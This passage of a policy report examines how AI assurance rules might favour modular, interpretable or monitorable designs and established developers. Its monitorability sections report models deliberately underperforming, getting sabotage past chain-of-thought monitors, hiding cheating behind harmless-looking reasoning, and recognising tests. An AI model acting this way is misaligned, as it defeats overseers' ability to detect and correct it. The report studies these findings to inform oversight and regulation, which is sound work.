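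A developer could then make two versions from one training run, with the dangerous knowledge present only in the version for vetted users. Anthropic's public Fable model currently has such knowledge and relies on filters to block its use. If the knowledge were truly gone, an attacker who got past the filters would gain much less.

The developer would have to show that the removal had worked. Dangerous virology overlaps with ordinary biology, and a capable model might infer the missing facts from what remains or find them in documents a user supplies. Testers would therefore have to try hard to recover the ability, including by retraining the model on a small amount of relevant text, and repeat the attempt after each update. The method is also hard to apply to misalignment. Developers can label text about viruses, but they can't easily identify the text that led a model to overstate what a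 user had authorised.

### Verified code in place of an AI that acts

Engineers can sometimes keep the AI out of the finished system. Instead of having a model decide which network traffic to block, they could have it write a firewall program and a proof that the program meets its specification. A proof checker examines the proof, and the engineers deploy only the program. Later updates to the model do not change the firewall, so it does not need to be assured again.

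This architecture becomes more attractive as AI reduces the cost of proofs. In ARIA's 2025 interview, Dalrymple's leading idea for a demonstration was a formally verified firewall. He pointed out that an American military research programme had shown a decade earlier that verified software could be meaningfully secure, and he hoped AI would make producing it faster and cheaper. The proof checker also gives the model feedback that is hard to cheat, because a proof has to cover every case, not just those in a test.

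People must still trust the specification and its assumptions. Ammann wants better tools for auditing both, such as ones that show people unexpected cases that a specification allows. A regulator also needs a reason to believe that a proof applies to the program actually installed. Without one, a company that puts another company's module into a larger system cannot rely on the existing evidence about that module.

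ARIA hopes to extend this approach to systems that contain neural networks, such as a controller that keeps a power grid stable. AI would search for a certificate, a mathematical object whose existence guarantees the desired property, and a small trusted program would check it. Checking a certificate is much easier than finding one, which may be very hard. The approach suits only jobs that engineers can specify, so it can't replace a model that gives advice or helps with open-ended research.

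### Do modular systems perform as well?

Commercial experience often favours general models. ARIA decided not to fund a specialised AI, and Waymo abandoned separate models for tasks such as detecting pedestrians because it could not maintain them at scale. Research on teams of AI agents is more mixed. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) cites a mathematical result that OpenAI obtained with many agents working together, and other work in which teams improved benchmark results. It also cites work in which a single agent often matched a team of identical ones, and a comparison of 260 configurations in which coordination reduced accuracy on tasks whose steps depend on one another.

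Some single models only look modular. In a "mixture of experts", many layers each contain several small networks called experts, and a router saves computing by activating only a few of them for each word or fragment of text. Developers train the experts and routers together to make the whole model's predictions accurate, usually without assigning any expert a subject. One answer can draw on different experts in every layer, and changing any of them alters what later layers receive. An assessor therefore cannot approve a medical expert separately from a legal one, so the re-assurance saving in the example does not apply.

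### Safe agents in unsafe teams

A system may behave badly even if each of its parts behaves well alone. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single AI agents with teams in which one manager agent divided the work among eight programmer agents. Every agent in a team ran on the same Claude model as the single agent, and the researchers repeated the comparison with five models.

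In one task, agents had to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The instructions said that treatment cost $4,000, discharge cost $500 and a missed case was fatal. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient. It could not do both, because 28 of the 100 test patients had sepsis, and catching the 27 needed to reach 95% would cost an average of at least $1,445 per patient. The agents therefore had to choose between safety and cost.

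Teams usually made worse choices than single agents. Teams running on Mythos Preview, the most capable model tested, had a sepsis detection rate 59 percentage points lower than single agents and missed 16 or 17 more patients in the test set. The gap was 36 points for Opus 4.7 and 35 for Opus 4.6, but only about 5 for Opus 4.1 and 1 for Sonnet 4.6.

The researchers found that team members often stayed within their assigned tasks. They were less likely than a single agent to test the complete program, notice that it was missing patients and try to fix it. Across the five models, single agents caught 24 percentage points more cases than teams, but the gap shrank to 4 points after the researchers adjusted for those three behaviours. This analysis is correlational, and runs with more testing may have differed in other ways. It still suggests a problem for modular design, because a narrow job makes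 an agent easier to assess but also gives it less reason to look for failures in the whole system.

The other programming task was to recommend news articles while balancing attracting readers against avoiding misinformation. Mythos Preview had the smallest gap on this task, at 3 points, while the other models' gaps were between 12 and 17. An assessor who saw only one of the two tasks would have drawn the wrong conclusion about how well Mythos Preview works in teams. The responsibility explanation was also weaker on this task and held consistently only for Opus 4.7.

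Asking agents to review one another's work or giving them a group chat did not reliably help. The most reliable remedy combined a safety document from the manager with a safety lead, a programmer who was responsible for the whole system and could change any part of it. On the sepsis task, teams with both caught 32 percentage points more cases than ordinary teams and somewhat outperformed single agents. This remedy works partly by relaxing modularity, because the safety lead needs broad permissions and knowledge of the whole system.

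Paliskara and colleagues studied agents that serve different people and share a limited resource. They compared a team with one agent per person to a single coordinator serving everyone, in 77 scenarios across four settings. Teams whose agents could exchange messages did worse than the coordinator in all four settings. The table gives results for two of the five models:

| Setting and measure | Opus 5: coordinator / team | Sonnet 5: coordinator / team |
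|---|---|---|
| Shared computing budget (share of best possible value) | 64% / 30% | 32% / 12% |
| Software changes before a deadline (share of best possible value) | 92% / 81% | 93% / 78% |
| Clinic (urgent patient seen in time and displaced patient rebooked) | 84% / 71% | 74% / 65% |

In the fourth setting, personal assistants arranged a shared meal or trip, and one person made a particular request, such as ordering only a side dish. The coordinator honoured the request about twice as often as the team did. In at least 94% of the team runs that ended in an order or booking, someone had sent the request to the agent that placed it. But that agent received the request in time in only 47% to 67% of runs, depending on the model. It could act before its waiting messages arrived, so the order could be wrong even if each agent was competent.

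When the researchers reran failed cases without any change, Opus 5 teams honoured the request 46% of the time, compared with 73% when the software blocked agents from placing an order until they had read their messages. In the clinic, better instructions raised the Opus 5 team's success rate from 71% to 95%, above the coordinator's 84%. Each remedy addressed a fault that the researchers had found in that particular setting, so neither is a general solution.

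These studies do not directly test a product made of separately trained modules. In Srinivasan and colleagues' study, all the agents in a team used the same model, and in Paliskara and colleagues' study, the agents served different people's interests. Specialists from one developer might cooperate better, or might misunderstand one another more often. Either way, an assessor would have to test the team as well as each agent, because good test results for each agent were not enough to predict how a team would behave.

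### Which requirements would reward modularity?

Assurance requirements would favour modular AI only if they let developers reuse evidence about unchanged modules. Computer security evaluators and EASA already allow this in some cases. If a regulator required a full $20 million assessment of the assembled product after every update, the developer in the example would save nothing and might still have to pay for the interface checks.

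The computing cost of testing agents together need not be prohibitive. Paliskara and colleagues report that running 74 of their scenarios once with Opus 5 teams processes about 3.4 billion tokens. At Fable 5.2's input price of $8 per million tokens, that would cost about $27,000, and 20 repetitions would cost about $540,000, far below the $18 million limit in the example. The harder problem is knowing which combinations to test, because the sepsis failures came from work that no agent had been told to do.

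Developers can get part of the saving without dividing the central model. They can restrict its permissions, put replaceable filters around it, and have it write verified programs for jobs that engineers can specify. Assurance requirements are more likely to encourage this arrangement than a collection of narrow models, because it keeps the general abilities that customers pay for. The central model would have to be assured again whenever it changed, and would probably account for most of the cost.

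## Could assurance requirements favour models whose workings can be read?

An assessor who can test a model only from the outside has to estimate how often it fails. With ordinary software, the assessor can also read the program and see why it behaves as it does, which is why DO-178C calls for developers to trace each requirement to code. If people could read a model in a similar way, its developer might need fewer tests. Strict assurance requirements would then favour readable models.

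Developers can build a network to be readable, use tools to interpret an ordinary network after training, or have a model reason in text that people can follow. The costs differ greatly, and if one approach works, developers may have no reason to pay for another.

### Networks built to be readable

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, made the best-known case for readable models in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019). She argued that an explanation added to a black-box model afterwards must misdescribe the model in some cases, because an explanation that matched it in every case would be equivalent to the model itself. She also argued that readable models are often just as accurate on data with meaningful variables. In one of her examples, a few rules about age, sex and previous offences predicted re-arrest about as well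 as COMPAS, a commercial tool that can use more than 130 inputs.

That is not true of all such data. In the Spanish bank study, machine learning predicted defaults better than a simpler method, so a bank that used the simpler one would have had to hold more capital. Short rules are even less promising for language, because a single word means little without the words around it.

OpenAI researchers have tried to make small language models readable by removing most of their connections. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained models on Python code and set all but the largest weights to zero after every training step. They started with a full network and gradually kept fewer weights, until only about one in 1,000 remained in the sparsest models.

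The researchers then wrote 20 simple tasks. For each one, they searched for the smallest part of the network that could still do the task when the rest was frozen at its average activity. They call this part a circuit. Circuits in the sparse models were about one-sixteenth the size of those in ordinary models that predicted code equally well.

One task is to close a quotation with the same kind of mark that opened it. The circuit for this has nine connections. One neuron detects an opening mark, and another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. Later, an attention head, a component that carries information forward from earlier text, finds the mark and copies its type. When the researchers deleted such circuits and left the rest of the network intact, performance on the tasks fell sharply.

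Another circuit determines whether a list needs one closing bracket or two by averaging a signal for opening brackets over all the preceding text. Two brackets in 20 tokens average 0.1, but two in 200 average 0.01, which is less than the 0.05 from one bracket in 20. The researchers therefore expected the model to mistake a long nested list for a simple one, and it did. Ordinary models of similar ability made the same mistake. An assessor would value this result because it came from reading the circuit and a tester might never have tried such a long list.

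Interpreting each circuit by hand took a researcher about a day, and the circuits had been chosen from ones that looked simple. At that rate, 10,000 behaviours would take one person about 45 years, although AI could do much of the work. The computing is harder to reduce. Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much as ordinary models of comparable ability, both to train and to run, partly because AI chips work best on full blocks of numbers and scattered zeros barely speed them up.

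Gao and colleagues consider it infeasible to build a frontier model this way. They suggest training a sparse model to imitate an ordinary one on a narrow subject, such as deception, and using the findings in a safety case. A follow-up, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026), did not make sparse models cheaper, but it found that many of their surviving weights can be explained one at a time, unlike those in ordinary models.

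Other readable designs may cost less, but developers can lose readability when they try to recover performance. *Anthropic's SoLU (Softmax Linear Unit)*, a summary of earlier research, describes a network designed to discourage superposition, in which the same neurons store several concepts. The design reduced performance, and an extra step that rescaled the signals restored it. Anthropic's researchers came to believe that the improvement may have come partly from superposition returning in the weaker signals.

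### Tools for reading ordinary networks

A common tool for reading an ordinary network is the sparse autoencoder, a second network that re-expresses the first one's activity as a few "features", many of which match concepts people recognise. Goodfire's *On optimism for interpretability* says that researchers have used such methods to find understandable circuits in language and image models, though Goodfire is an interpretability company with an interest in the methods' success. An assessor would also need evidence that the second network describes the first accurately. Gao and colleagues warn that circuits found this way may partly reflect the tool instead of the model, which is close to Rudin's objection.

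The autoencoder may often be unnecessary. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that a model's own neurons describe its activity as sparsely as an autoencoder's features do, and they traced circuits directly through the neurons. Researchers had turned to autoencoders because single neurons often respond to several unrelated concepts. The result suggests that an ordinary network can be studied without first translating its activity into an autoencoder's features, though it does not show that every neuron responds to only one concept.

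If this holds for frontier models, developers have less reason to pay 100 times as much for a network built to be readable. But an assessor needs to know how the neurons work together as well as what each one responds to. The bracket circuit fails because of how it averages its signal, and knowing that one of its parts detects brackets isn't enough to predict that failure. Sparse networks still have an advantage because their circuits are smaller and their individual weights are easier to explain.

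### Models that reason in text

Many frontier models write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer. This text is cheap to inspect, and a second model can monitor it as it appears. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025), whose contributors included researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, recommended investing in this kind of monitoring. It also warned that monitors miss some misbehaviour and that changes in how developers build models could make the text less informative.

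A model's written reasoning is most informative when the model cannot solve the problem without it. A network's layers limit how many steps it can carry out before it produces the next token. If a problem needs more steps, the model has to write down intermediate results and read them back. On easier problems, the written reasoning may have little to do with the answer. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026) reports that models can answer school mathematics problems correctly while writing invalid reasoning. When the researchers swapped the reasoning text, accuracy collapsed only on large problems.

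Developers can measure how much the text reveals. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) defines monitorability as a monitor's ability to predict properties of a model's behaviour, such as whether the model is cheating. OpenAI built 13 evaluations to measure this. In some, testers add a hint to a question and check whether a monitor can tell from the reasoning that the hint changed the answer. Others use problems that can be solved in only a few ways, or tasks where testers can independently verify whether the model cheated.

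In almost every setting, monitors that read the reasoning did much better than monitors that saw only actions and answers. Most of the frontier models were fairly easy to monitor, and longer reasoning made monitoring easier. Monitoring worked less well in some cases, including a test of whether models change their judgements to please a user, where monitorability was very low.

### The monitorability tax

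OpenAI found that a small model that reasons for longer can nearly match a large model that reasons briefly, and is easier to monitor. The developer must use more computing and accept slightly lower performance, which OpenAI calls a "monitorability tax". OpenAI gives no single figure for the tax. It trained each model only once and did not count the time users spend waiting for longer answers.

Suppose, with invented prices, that the large model uses 2,000 tokens per task at $10 per million, or 2 cents, while the small model uses 15,000 tokens at $2 per million, or 3 cents. The tax is 1 cent per task. A developer can reduce it by using the small model only for risky work. OpenAI also found that asking models follow-up questions about what they had done improved monitorability. This adds cost only for the tasks someone wants to examine more closely.

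The tax gives developers a reason to shorten the reasoning. In *Monitorability Is Trainable*, Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026) trained one of OpenAI's open models to reason more briefly. Another model rated how complete and understandable the reasoning was on a scale from 0 to 4. On hard science questions, the average rating fell from 3.79 to 3.48.

They recovered part of the loss with further training. For each question, they generated several pairs of reasoning and answer, and rewarded reasoning that made its own answer easier to predict. Ignoring an adjustment for length, the reward was

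log(probability of the answer given its own reasoning ÷ average probability of the answer given each sampled reasoning)

If the answer has a probability of 0.8 after its own reasoning and 0.4 on average, the ratio is 2 and the reward is positive. If the reasoning makes no difference, the ratio is 1 and the reward is zero. This training recovered 56% of the lost score on the science questions and kept 80% of the token saving. On competition mathematics, it recovered only 24% of the lost score and kept 73% of the saving. The score measures how clear and complete the text looks, so it does not directly measure how much misbehaviour a monitor would catch.

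### The pull away from text

Some researchers want models to reason without text because long chains of thought are expensive. In "latent" reasoning, the intermediate steps stay as numbers inside the network. *Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?* (2026) notes that it is unclear how well reasoning can still be monitored after this change.

A related technique, recurrent depth, runs the same layers several times before producing a token. A network with 100 layers that loops through them eight times can carry out 800 steps without producing any text. Slashdot's *OpenAI's New Reasoning Technique Alarms AI Safety Experts* (2026) quotes press reports that OpenAI used recurrent depth in its Astra model. Redwood Research's *An operationalization of opaque serial depth* proposes a way to measure how much step-by-step reasoning an architecture allows outside the text. Redwood,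 an AI safety group, wants developers to disclose this kind of information.

Monitorability can also fall without a change of architecture. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says Humans Need to Be Able to Monitor How AI Thinks* reports that Tomek Korbak, then at OpenAI, attributed Astra's decline to greater intelligence, not architecture. OpenAI's later *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) suggests that both can contribute. It found that some architectural changes improve a model's reasoning without text, as does better prediction of text in the first stage of training. draganover's *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (2026) collected further evidence for the effect of better prediction. A developer might therefore have to give up ordinary improvements to keep its model's reasoning readable.

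OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good*, published in March 2026, treated models' poor control over their reasoning text as reassuring. By September, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reported that Astra controlled its reasoning text better than the previous model and was less likely to include incriminating information there. When testers told it to avoid detection, it could deliberately underperform without being caught and could sometimes get sabotage past the monitors. OpenAI found no sign of reasoning hidden in a secret code.

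The UK's AI Security Institute has seen a similar trend in its own tests. Its *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2 December 2026) reports that several of the properties that make AI systems monitorable are weakening.

### What developers have committed to

OpenAI calls preserving monitorability "a core goal" of its research. Its main rule is not to reward or punish a model for what it writes in its reasoning. OpenAI's chief scientist explains in the essay *An Alien Mind* (Pachocki, 2026) that training only on results gives the model no direct incentive to hide bad intentions in its reasoning. OpenAI hid the reasoning of its first reasoning model from users partly to protect it from pressure to look acceptable.

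The rule is hard to keep. Pachocki writes that models now mix reasoning with messages to people and other AIs, and developers have to supervise those messages. OpenAI has also broken the rule by accident. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* examined OpenAI's investigation of one such mistake, and the reviewer judged that OpenAI's evidence removed about 80% of the extra concern the mistake would otherwise have caused.

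OpenAI reports monitorability results in its system cards and has released some of its tests for other developers. According to Gizmodo, OpenAI also says in Astra's system card that it will not accept further loss of monitoring "beyond a limit", but does not define the limit. So an outside assessor could check whether OpenAI had published the results, but not whether it had kept this promise. Korbak and colleagues asked all frontier developers to consider how their decisions affect monitorability, but a paper by employees does not bind their companies.

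### Would an assessor accept the evidence?

Developers already connect readability with assurance. Anthropic's *Decomposing language models into understandable components* says that networks are hard to certify as safe because nobody understands why their arithmetic produces the behaviour it does. OpenAI calls monitorability "a core pillar" of its safety cases.

A circuit can provide good evidence about one behaviour, such as how the model closes a quotation, but it does not show that the rest of the network is harmless. To rule out deception, an assessor would have to know that no circuit produces it, and a list of the circuits found so far cannot establish that. Circuits are therefore more useful for finding faults and checking narrow claims than for approving a whole model.

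A safety argument based on readable reasoning is easier to complete. A developer could show that the model cannot do a dangerous task without writing out its reasoning, and then that a monitor would notice that reasoning. *A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring* (2025) says that developers still need methods for showing what a model can do without text, along with other significant advances. Even a good result would apply only to the model tested. As Astra showed, a new version can weaken the evidence within months, so the developer would have to repeat this work for each release.

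How good the monitor must be depends on its purpose. Anwar and colleagues also trained a small model to cheat on programming tasks while hiding this from a monitor, which caught only 1.4% of the cheating. After their repair, the monitor caught 37.4% and raised false alarms on 3.9% of honest answers. If detections are independent, it would have a 99% chance of catching at least one of ten cheats. That could be enough to discover before release that a model cheats, but a monitor that misses more than six in ten cheats would be far too weak to block a single catastrophic action.

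### Could testing outcomes be enough?

An assessor may not need to read a model's workings if its results are good. Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it worked, and a clinical trial showed how well IDx-DR performed in a clinic. OpenAI accepted a similar trade-off when it released Astra, which was harder to monitor than its predecessor but behaved better in tests. Across more than 54,000 simulated coding tasks, it was flagged about half as often for more serious misbehaviour.

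Outcome testing works well when failures are frequent enough to count and the tests resemble real use. Frontier models may not meet either condition, because their worst failures may be very rare and models such as Mythos 5.2 often seem to recognise tests. OpenAI acknowledges in its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that observing no failures does not establish reliability across settings.

Readable reasoning can make outcome tests more informative. If a model writes that it suspects it is being tested, the assessor can give less weight to its good behaviour. If it writes that it wanted to cheat but saw no opportunity, the assessor learns about a danger that the outcome alone would not reveal. But finding no such statements gives the assessor only limited reassurance, because the model may not have written down all its reasoning.

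### Would readability lower the total cost?

If a readable design needs m times as much computing to train, and ordinary training costs T, the extra training cost is (m − 1) × T. The design saves money only if it cuts assurance costs by more than that. With the earlier figures of $40 million for training GPT-4 and $10 million for assurance, the design could use at most 1.25 times the computing without raising total costs, even if it removed the whole assurance cost. For a $1 billion training run with the same assurance cost, the limit would be 1.01 times.

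Weight-sparse models need at least 100 times as much computing as comparable dense models. At GPT-4's scale, that would raise the training cost from $40 million to $4 billion, before counting the extra cost of running the model. They make more sense for small components, where a hundredfold increase may still be affordable. Even there, the extra computing can cancel the benefit of using a neural network. Collins and Embraer, for example, chose neural networks partly to save computing on aircraft, and a sparse network would probably lose that saving.

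The monitorability tax is much lower, but it applies to every task. If the tax is 1 cent per task and the model handles 100 million tasks a day, the developer pays an extra $1 million a day, or $30 million if the model is in use for a month before its successor arrives. Saving $10 million on tests would not cover this, but avoiding the six-week delay in the earlier example, worth $300 million, would cover it ten times over.

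Readable reasoning is most likely to be worth its cost if developers have to wait for evidence before they release a model. Pachocki expects AI progress to be increasingly limited by "confidence in monitoring", and OpenAI already says that monitoring Astra's use of tools has a "significant compute cost". But if developers could release models based on outcome tests alone, they would usually choose the cheaper, less readable model.

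### Would the rules reward it?

EASA's multicore rules influenced design because engineers could avoid all ten extra objectives by keeping only one core active. The frontier AI laws have no comparable exemption for readable models. Constantin (2026) writes in *Astra appears to think without showing its work* that Europe's code of practice turns monitorability reporting into a filing to the AI Office. A developer with a less readable model would have to report that, but could still release the model if it judged the risks acceptable.

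A stronger rule could require extra evidence from developers whose models do much of their reasoning outside text. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) is a possible starting point. It lists five conditions that monitoring depends on, with an indicator for each. One condition is that the model needs written reasoning to do complex work. Winter (2026) takes a firmer position in *Suspicious Minds*, arguing that advances in capability cannot come at the expense of scrutability.

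A badly designed rule could make a model's written reasoning an unreliable guide to its behaviour. If regulators penalised alarming statements in the reasoning, developers would have a reason to train models not to make them. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* cites experiments in which models punished for bad reasoning kept cheating but wrote harmless-looking text. To avoid this, a rule would have to reward results on tests such as the one with hidden hints, and discourage developers from training on the reasoning itself.

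Such a rule would give developers an incentive to keep models' reasoning in text and to avoid techniques such as recurrent depth unless the performance gain was worth more than the cost of the extra evidence. It would do little to encourage weight-sparse models, because developers could meet it with ordinary networks at a small fraction of the price.

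## Would assurance requirements entrench the leading AI developers?

Assurance requirements can favour particular companies as well as particular designs. A developer with many customers can spread the cost of evidence across them, while a newcomer may have to pay about as much before it has sold anything. This can lead to entrenchment, a lasting advantage that established firms or designs have because newcomers face higher costs.

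### How a fixed cost favours large firms

Suppose assurance costs each developer $50 million a year. A developer with $5 billion in annual revenue would spend 1% of it on assurance, and one with $100 million would spend half. If both have a 20% profit margin before assurance costs, the large developer's profit falls from $1 billion to $950 million, while the small one's $20 million profit becomes a $30 million loss. At that margin, a developer needs at least $250 million in annual revenue to break even.

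Only the fixed part of the cost has this effect. If assurance cost 1% of revenue, the small developer would pay $1 million and stay profitable. Some of the work, such as monitoring users' requests, grows with sales, but testing whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon takes about as many experts for a model with a thousand customers as for one with a hundred million.

Delay is also harder on newcomers. A start-up that spends $10 million a month and has nothing else to sell uses up $60 million during a six-month wait for approval. An established developer may lose more in sales, but it can keep selling its previous model and is less likely to run out of money.

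Experience adds to the advantage, because a firm's staff learn which evidence assessors accept. If, for example, the cost of an approval fell by 20% with each doubling of the number a developer had obtained, a developer that paid $50 million for its first approval would pay about $26 million for its eighth.

Established firms can also influence the standards. They can afford to send engineers to committee meetings for years, and those engineers can propose tests their employers already run. Lawmakers may copy the leading developers' existing practices. California requires large developers to publish a safety framework, which Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind were doing before the law passed, so complying cost them little. A newcomer can read their frameworks for free but still has to build the tests and hire the staff to carry out its own framework.

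### What happened when medical device rules were relaxed

The closest evidence comes from medical devices, because the FDA has moved some types of device into classes that need less evidence. High-risk (Class III) devices generally need full premarket approval, moderate-risk (Class II) devices usually use the cheaper 510(k) procedure, and most low-risk (Class I) devices need no review before sale. In a 2010 survey of 204 mostly young firms, dealing with the FDA cost an average of $75 million for premarket approval and $24 million for a 510(k).

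*Regulating the Innovators* (Rogers, 2025) compared medical device types that the FDA had reclassified with similar types that it hadn't. After a move from Class III to Class II, the number of firms submitting their first device to the FDA rose by 600%, but only from about one per device type every ten years to about seven. The FDA initiated this move for only 12 device types. After moves from Class II to Class I, the number of new firms filing patents rose by 72%, and prices for outpatient procedures that used the devices fell by 32%.

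Experience with the regulator mattered a great deal. After moves to Class II, submissions rose by about 850% among the quarter of firms with the least experience of FDA reviews, and by about 50% among the most experienced quarter. Larger firms in the data were not systematically more experienced, so the gap probably reflects knowledge of the process and not just money. The percentages exaggerate the gap somewhat, because inexperienced firms had made few submissions before. Fiedler's *Comments on “Regulating the Innovators”*, which discusses an earlier draft, notes that new entrants accounted for only about 30% of the additional devices, so established firms also benefited from the cheaper route.

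The study is stronger evidence that approval costs keep firms out than that rules for AI should be relaxed. Rogers found no clear change in serious injuries and deaths after devices moved to Class II, though the preferred estimate suggests that hospitalisations rose. The study also estimates that moving a type of device from Class III to Class II makes it less safe until about 30 years after its introduction. Frontier models are much younger, and developers are still discovering how they fail.

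*Innovation under Regulatory Uncertainty* (Stern, 2017) examines a different disadvantage, that of being first. The first firm to seek approval for a new kind of high-risk device waited 7.2 months, or 34%, longer than the next firm, which implies waits of about 28 months for the first firm and 21 for the next. The delay cost the first firm at least 7% of the total cost of bringing the device to market.

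FDA approval times had little to do with how novel the technology was, but approvals were meaningfully faster when the agency had published guidelines. Stern suggests that timely guidance and better communication could remove some of the uncertainty, according to Smith School of Business' *Counting the costs and opportunities of medical tech regulation*.

A new company that enters second can therefore benefit from work the pioneer paid for. But the Smith School of Business reports that the longer delay makes smaller device developers less likely to go first. Stern's results are for devices, whereas earlier studies of drugs found that early movers had a regulatory advantage.

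### What happened after Europe's privacy law

Economists have studied how markets responded to the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect in May 2018. The GDPR gave firms of every size new compliance work and the risk of large fines, though it is not an assurance requirement of the kind that applies to aircraft.

*Privacy & market concentration* (Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg, 2022) tracked which suppliers of advertising, audience measurement and similar services more than 27,000 websites used during 2018. One week after the EU's General Data Protection Regulation took effect, use of these suppliers had fallen by 15%. Websites were more likely to keep the largest suppliers, especially those owned by Google and Facebook, and the market became 17% more concentrated.

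Websites preferred Google without any regulator telling them to. The researchers suggest that websites may have kept large suppliers because those suppliers offered a better product or seemed less of a legal risk. A hospital or bank choosing an AI supplier might reason the same way, even if the law exempted small developers.

The change was mostly temporary. By the end of 2018, overall concentration had returned to its earlier level, although it was still 6.3% higher among advertising suppliers. European regulators did not fine anyone in this industry until the end of 2020, so websites may have relaxed once they saw little enforcement. The study therefore does not show whether strict enforcement would have made the change permanent.

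*GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janßen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022) examined 4.1 million apps in Google's app store between 2016 and 2019. More than a third of available apps disappeared when the GDPR took effect, and the rate of new app releases fell by 47.2%.

The researchers explain the fall with a fixed-cost model. A developer launches an app if it expects the revenue to exceed the cost of development. Suppose a developer expects an app to cost $10,000 and earn $12,000. If the law adds $1,500 in compliance costs and reduces advertising revenue by $1,000, the developer expects to spend $11,500 and earn $11,000, so it does not launch the app. The owner of an app already in the store has already paid for development, and removes the app only if its remaining revenue would not cover the cost of compliance.

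Some of the missing apps would have found users. Developers often cannot predict which apps will succeed, and the number of new apps that reached 10,000 or 100,000 installations within a year fell nearly as much as the total number of launches. In a survey of 650 German developers, one in seven had removed an app because of the law, and one in eleven had decided not to release an app they had already built.

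But the law affected developers almost everywhere, which left no good group of unaffected apps for comparison. It also restricted how apps could earn money from personal data, so part of the fall came from lost revenue. An assurance requirement that only added costs might have had a smaller effect.

### Do small firms always bear the heaviest burden?

*The Cost of Regulatory Compliance in the United States* (Trebbi, Zhang and Simkovic, 2023) uses data on what employees do to estimate how much of their time goes to complying with regulation. From 2002 to 2014, this work took up 1.34% to 3.33% of the average firm's wage bill. In Trebbi and Zhang's published version, the share was highest among firms with about 500 employees, where it was 47% higher than in the smallest firms and 18% higher than in the largest. The share was therefore about 25% higher in the largest firms than in the smallest.

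This is evidence that regulation does not always cost the smallest firms most. The estimate omits outside lawyers and consultants, but industry surveys cited in the Cato Institute's *The Cost of Regulatory Compliance in the United States* put outside advisers at only 2.8% of compliance costs in finance and 8.7% in manufacturing. More seriously, the estimate omits firms that never opened because compliance would have cost too much. They have no employees to count, and the app study suggests there can be many of them.

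Exemptions could produce a similar pattern. If a rule with a fixed cost of $50 million exempted developers with revenue below $500 million, the burden would be highest just above that limit:

| Annual revenue | Burden with no exemption | Burden with the exemption |
|---|---|---|
| $100 million | 50% | 0 |
| $400 million | 12.5% | 0 |
| $600 million | 8.3% | 8.3% |
| $5 billion | 1% | 1% |

A developer approaching the limit would have a reason to grow more slowly or to sell itself to a larger company. Legislators could reduce this effect by phasing in the duties as revenue rises.

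### Which AI developers are exempt?

Frontier AI laws already exempt most small developers. As passed in 2025, California's SB 53 covers developers that train a model with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, but requires a safety framework only from those with annual revenue above $500 million. The EU AI Act, as adopted in 2024, has no revenue threshold for its main safety duties. It presumes that a model poses systemic risk if training took more than 10^25 operations, though the European Commission can designate a model that used less.

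Compute limits spare small firms as long as the most capable models need enormous amounts of computing, which has become less certain. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* on 4 December that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, had used fewer than 10^26 operations. California requires a report only on models above that limit, so a developer could release one of the world's most capable models without having to report on it.

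The next day, backslashN (2026) pointed out in *backslashN's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, that the figure includes the later stages of training, and called this bad news for proposed international agreements that depend on monitoring large computing clusters. A commenter noted in reply that Kaplan's wording does not rule out that Anthropic's largest models used more than 10^26 operations. The EU's lower limit would still apply to models that used between 10^25 and 10^26 operations.

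A computing threshold too high to cover all of the leaders' models does not burden their smaller competitors either. The risk of entrenchment comes from how legislators might respond as models need less computing. If the computing needed for a given ability fell by two-thirds each year, a model that needs 10^26 operations today would need about 1.1 × 10^25 in two years. Legislators could keep lowering the threshold, which would bring in more small firms, including some whose models are not dangerous. They could instead base the duties on what a model can do, which would track the danger better, but a small developer might then have to pay for expensive tests just to find out whether it was exempt.

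### Open-weight developers and firms that adapt models

An open-weight developer publishes its model's weights, so anyone can download the model, run it and change it. Many users never pay the developer, which leaves less revenue to cover a fixed cost. The developer also gives up most of its control over safeguards. Anthropic can improve Fable's filters after release or block a dangerous user, but someone who has downloaded an open-weight model can delete its filters, and the developer can't take the model back.

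An assessor would have to judge an open-weight model without its external safeguards. If the rules demanded strong evidence that nobody could misuse the model, even a wealthy developer might be unable to publish the weights. Removing dangerous knowledge before release could help, because the safeguard would be part of what users download. The EU exempts free and open-source models from some of its documentation duties, but not if they pose systemic risk.

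These rules matter to other companies too, because open weights let a firm build a product without training a model from scratch. A firm that adapts an existing model may spend very little on training, so assurance may not be a small addition to its budget. The European Commission's July 2025 guidelines largely spare such firms, because a firm generally counts as the provider of a modified model only if the modification used more than a third of the computing that went into the original. For a model trained with 10^25 operations, that is about 3.3 × 10^24, far more than a typical adaptation needs.

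Without an exemption like this, firms that adapt the same model would repeat much of each other's work. If 200 firms each had to pay for a $20 million assessment, they would spend $4 billion in total. But the exemption leaves those firms reliant on the original developer's evidence, which may not cover the behaviour they have changed. They may also compete with that developer for customers.

### The argument over regulatory capture

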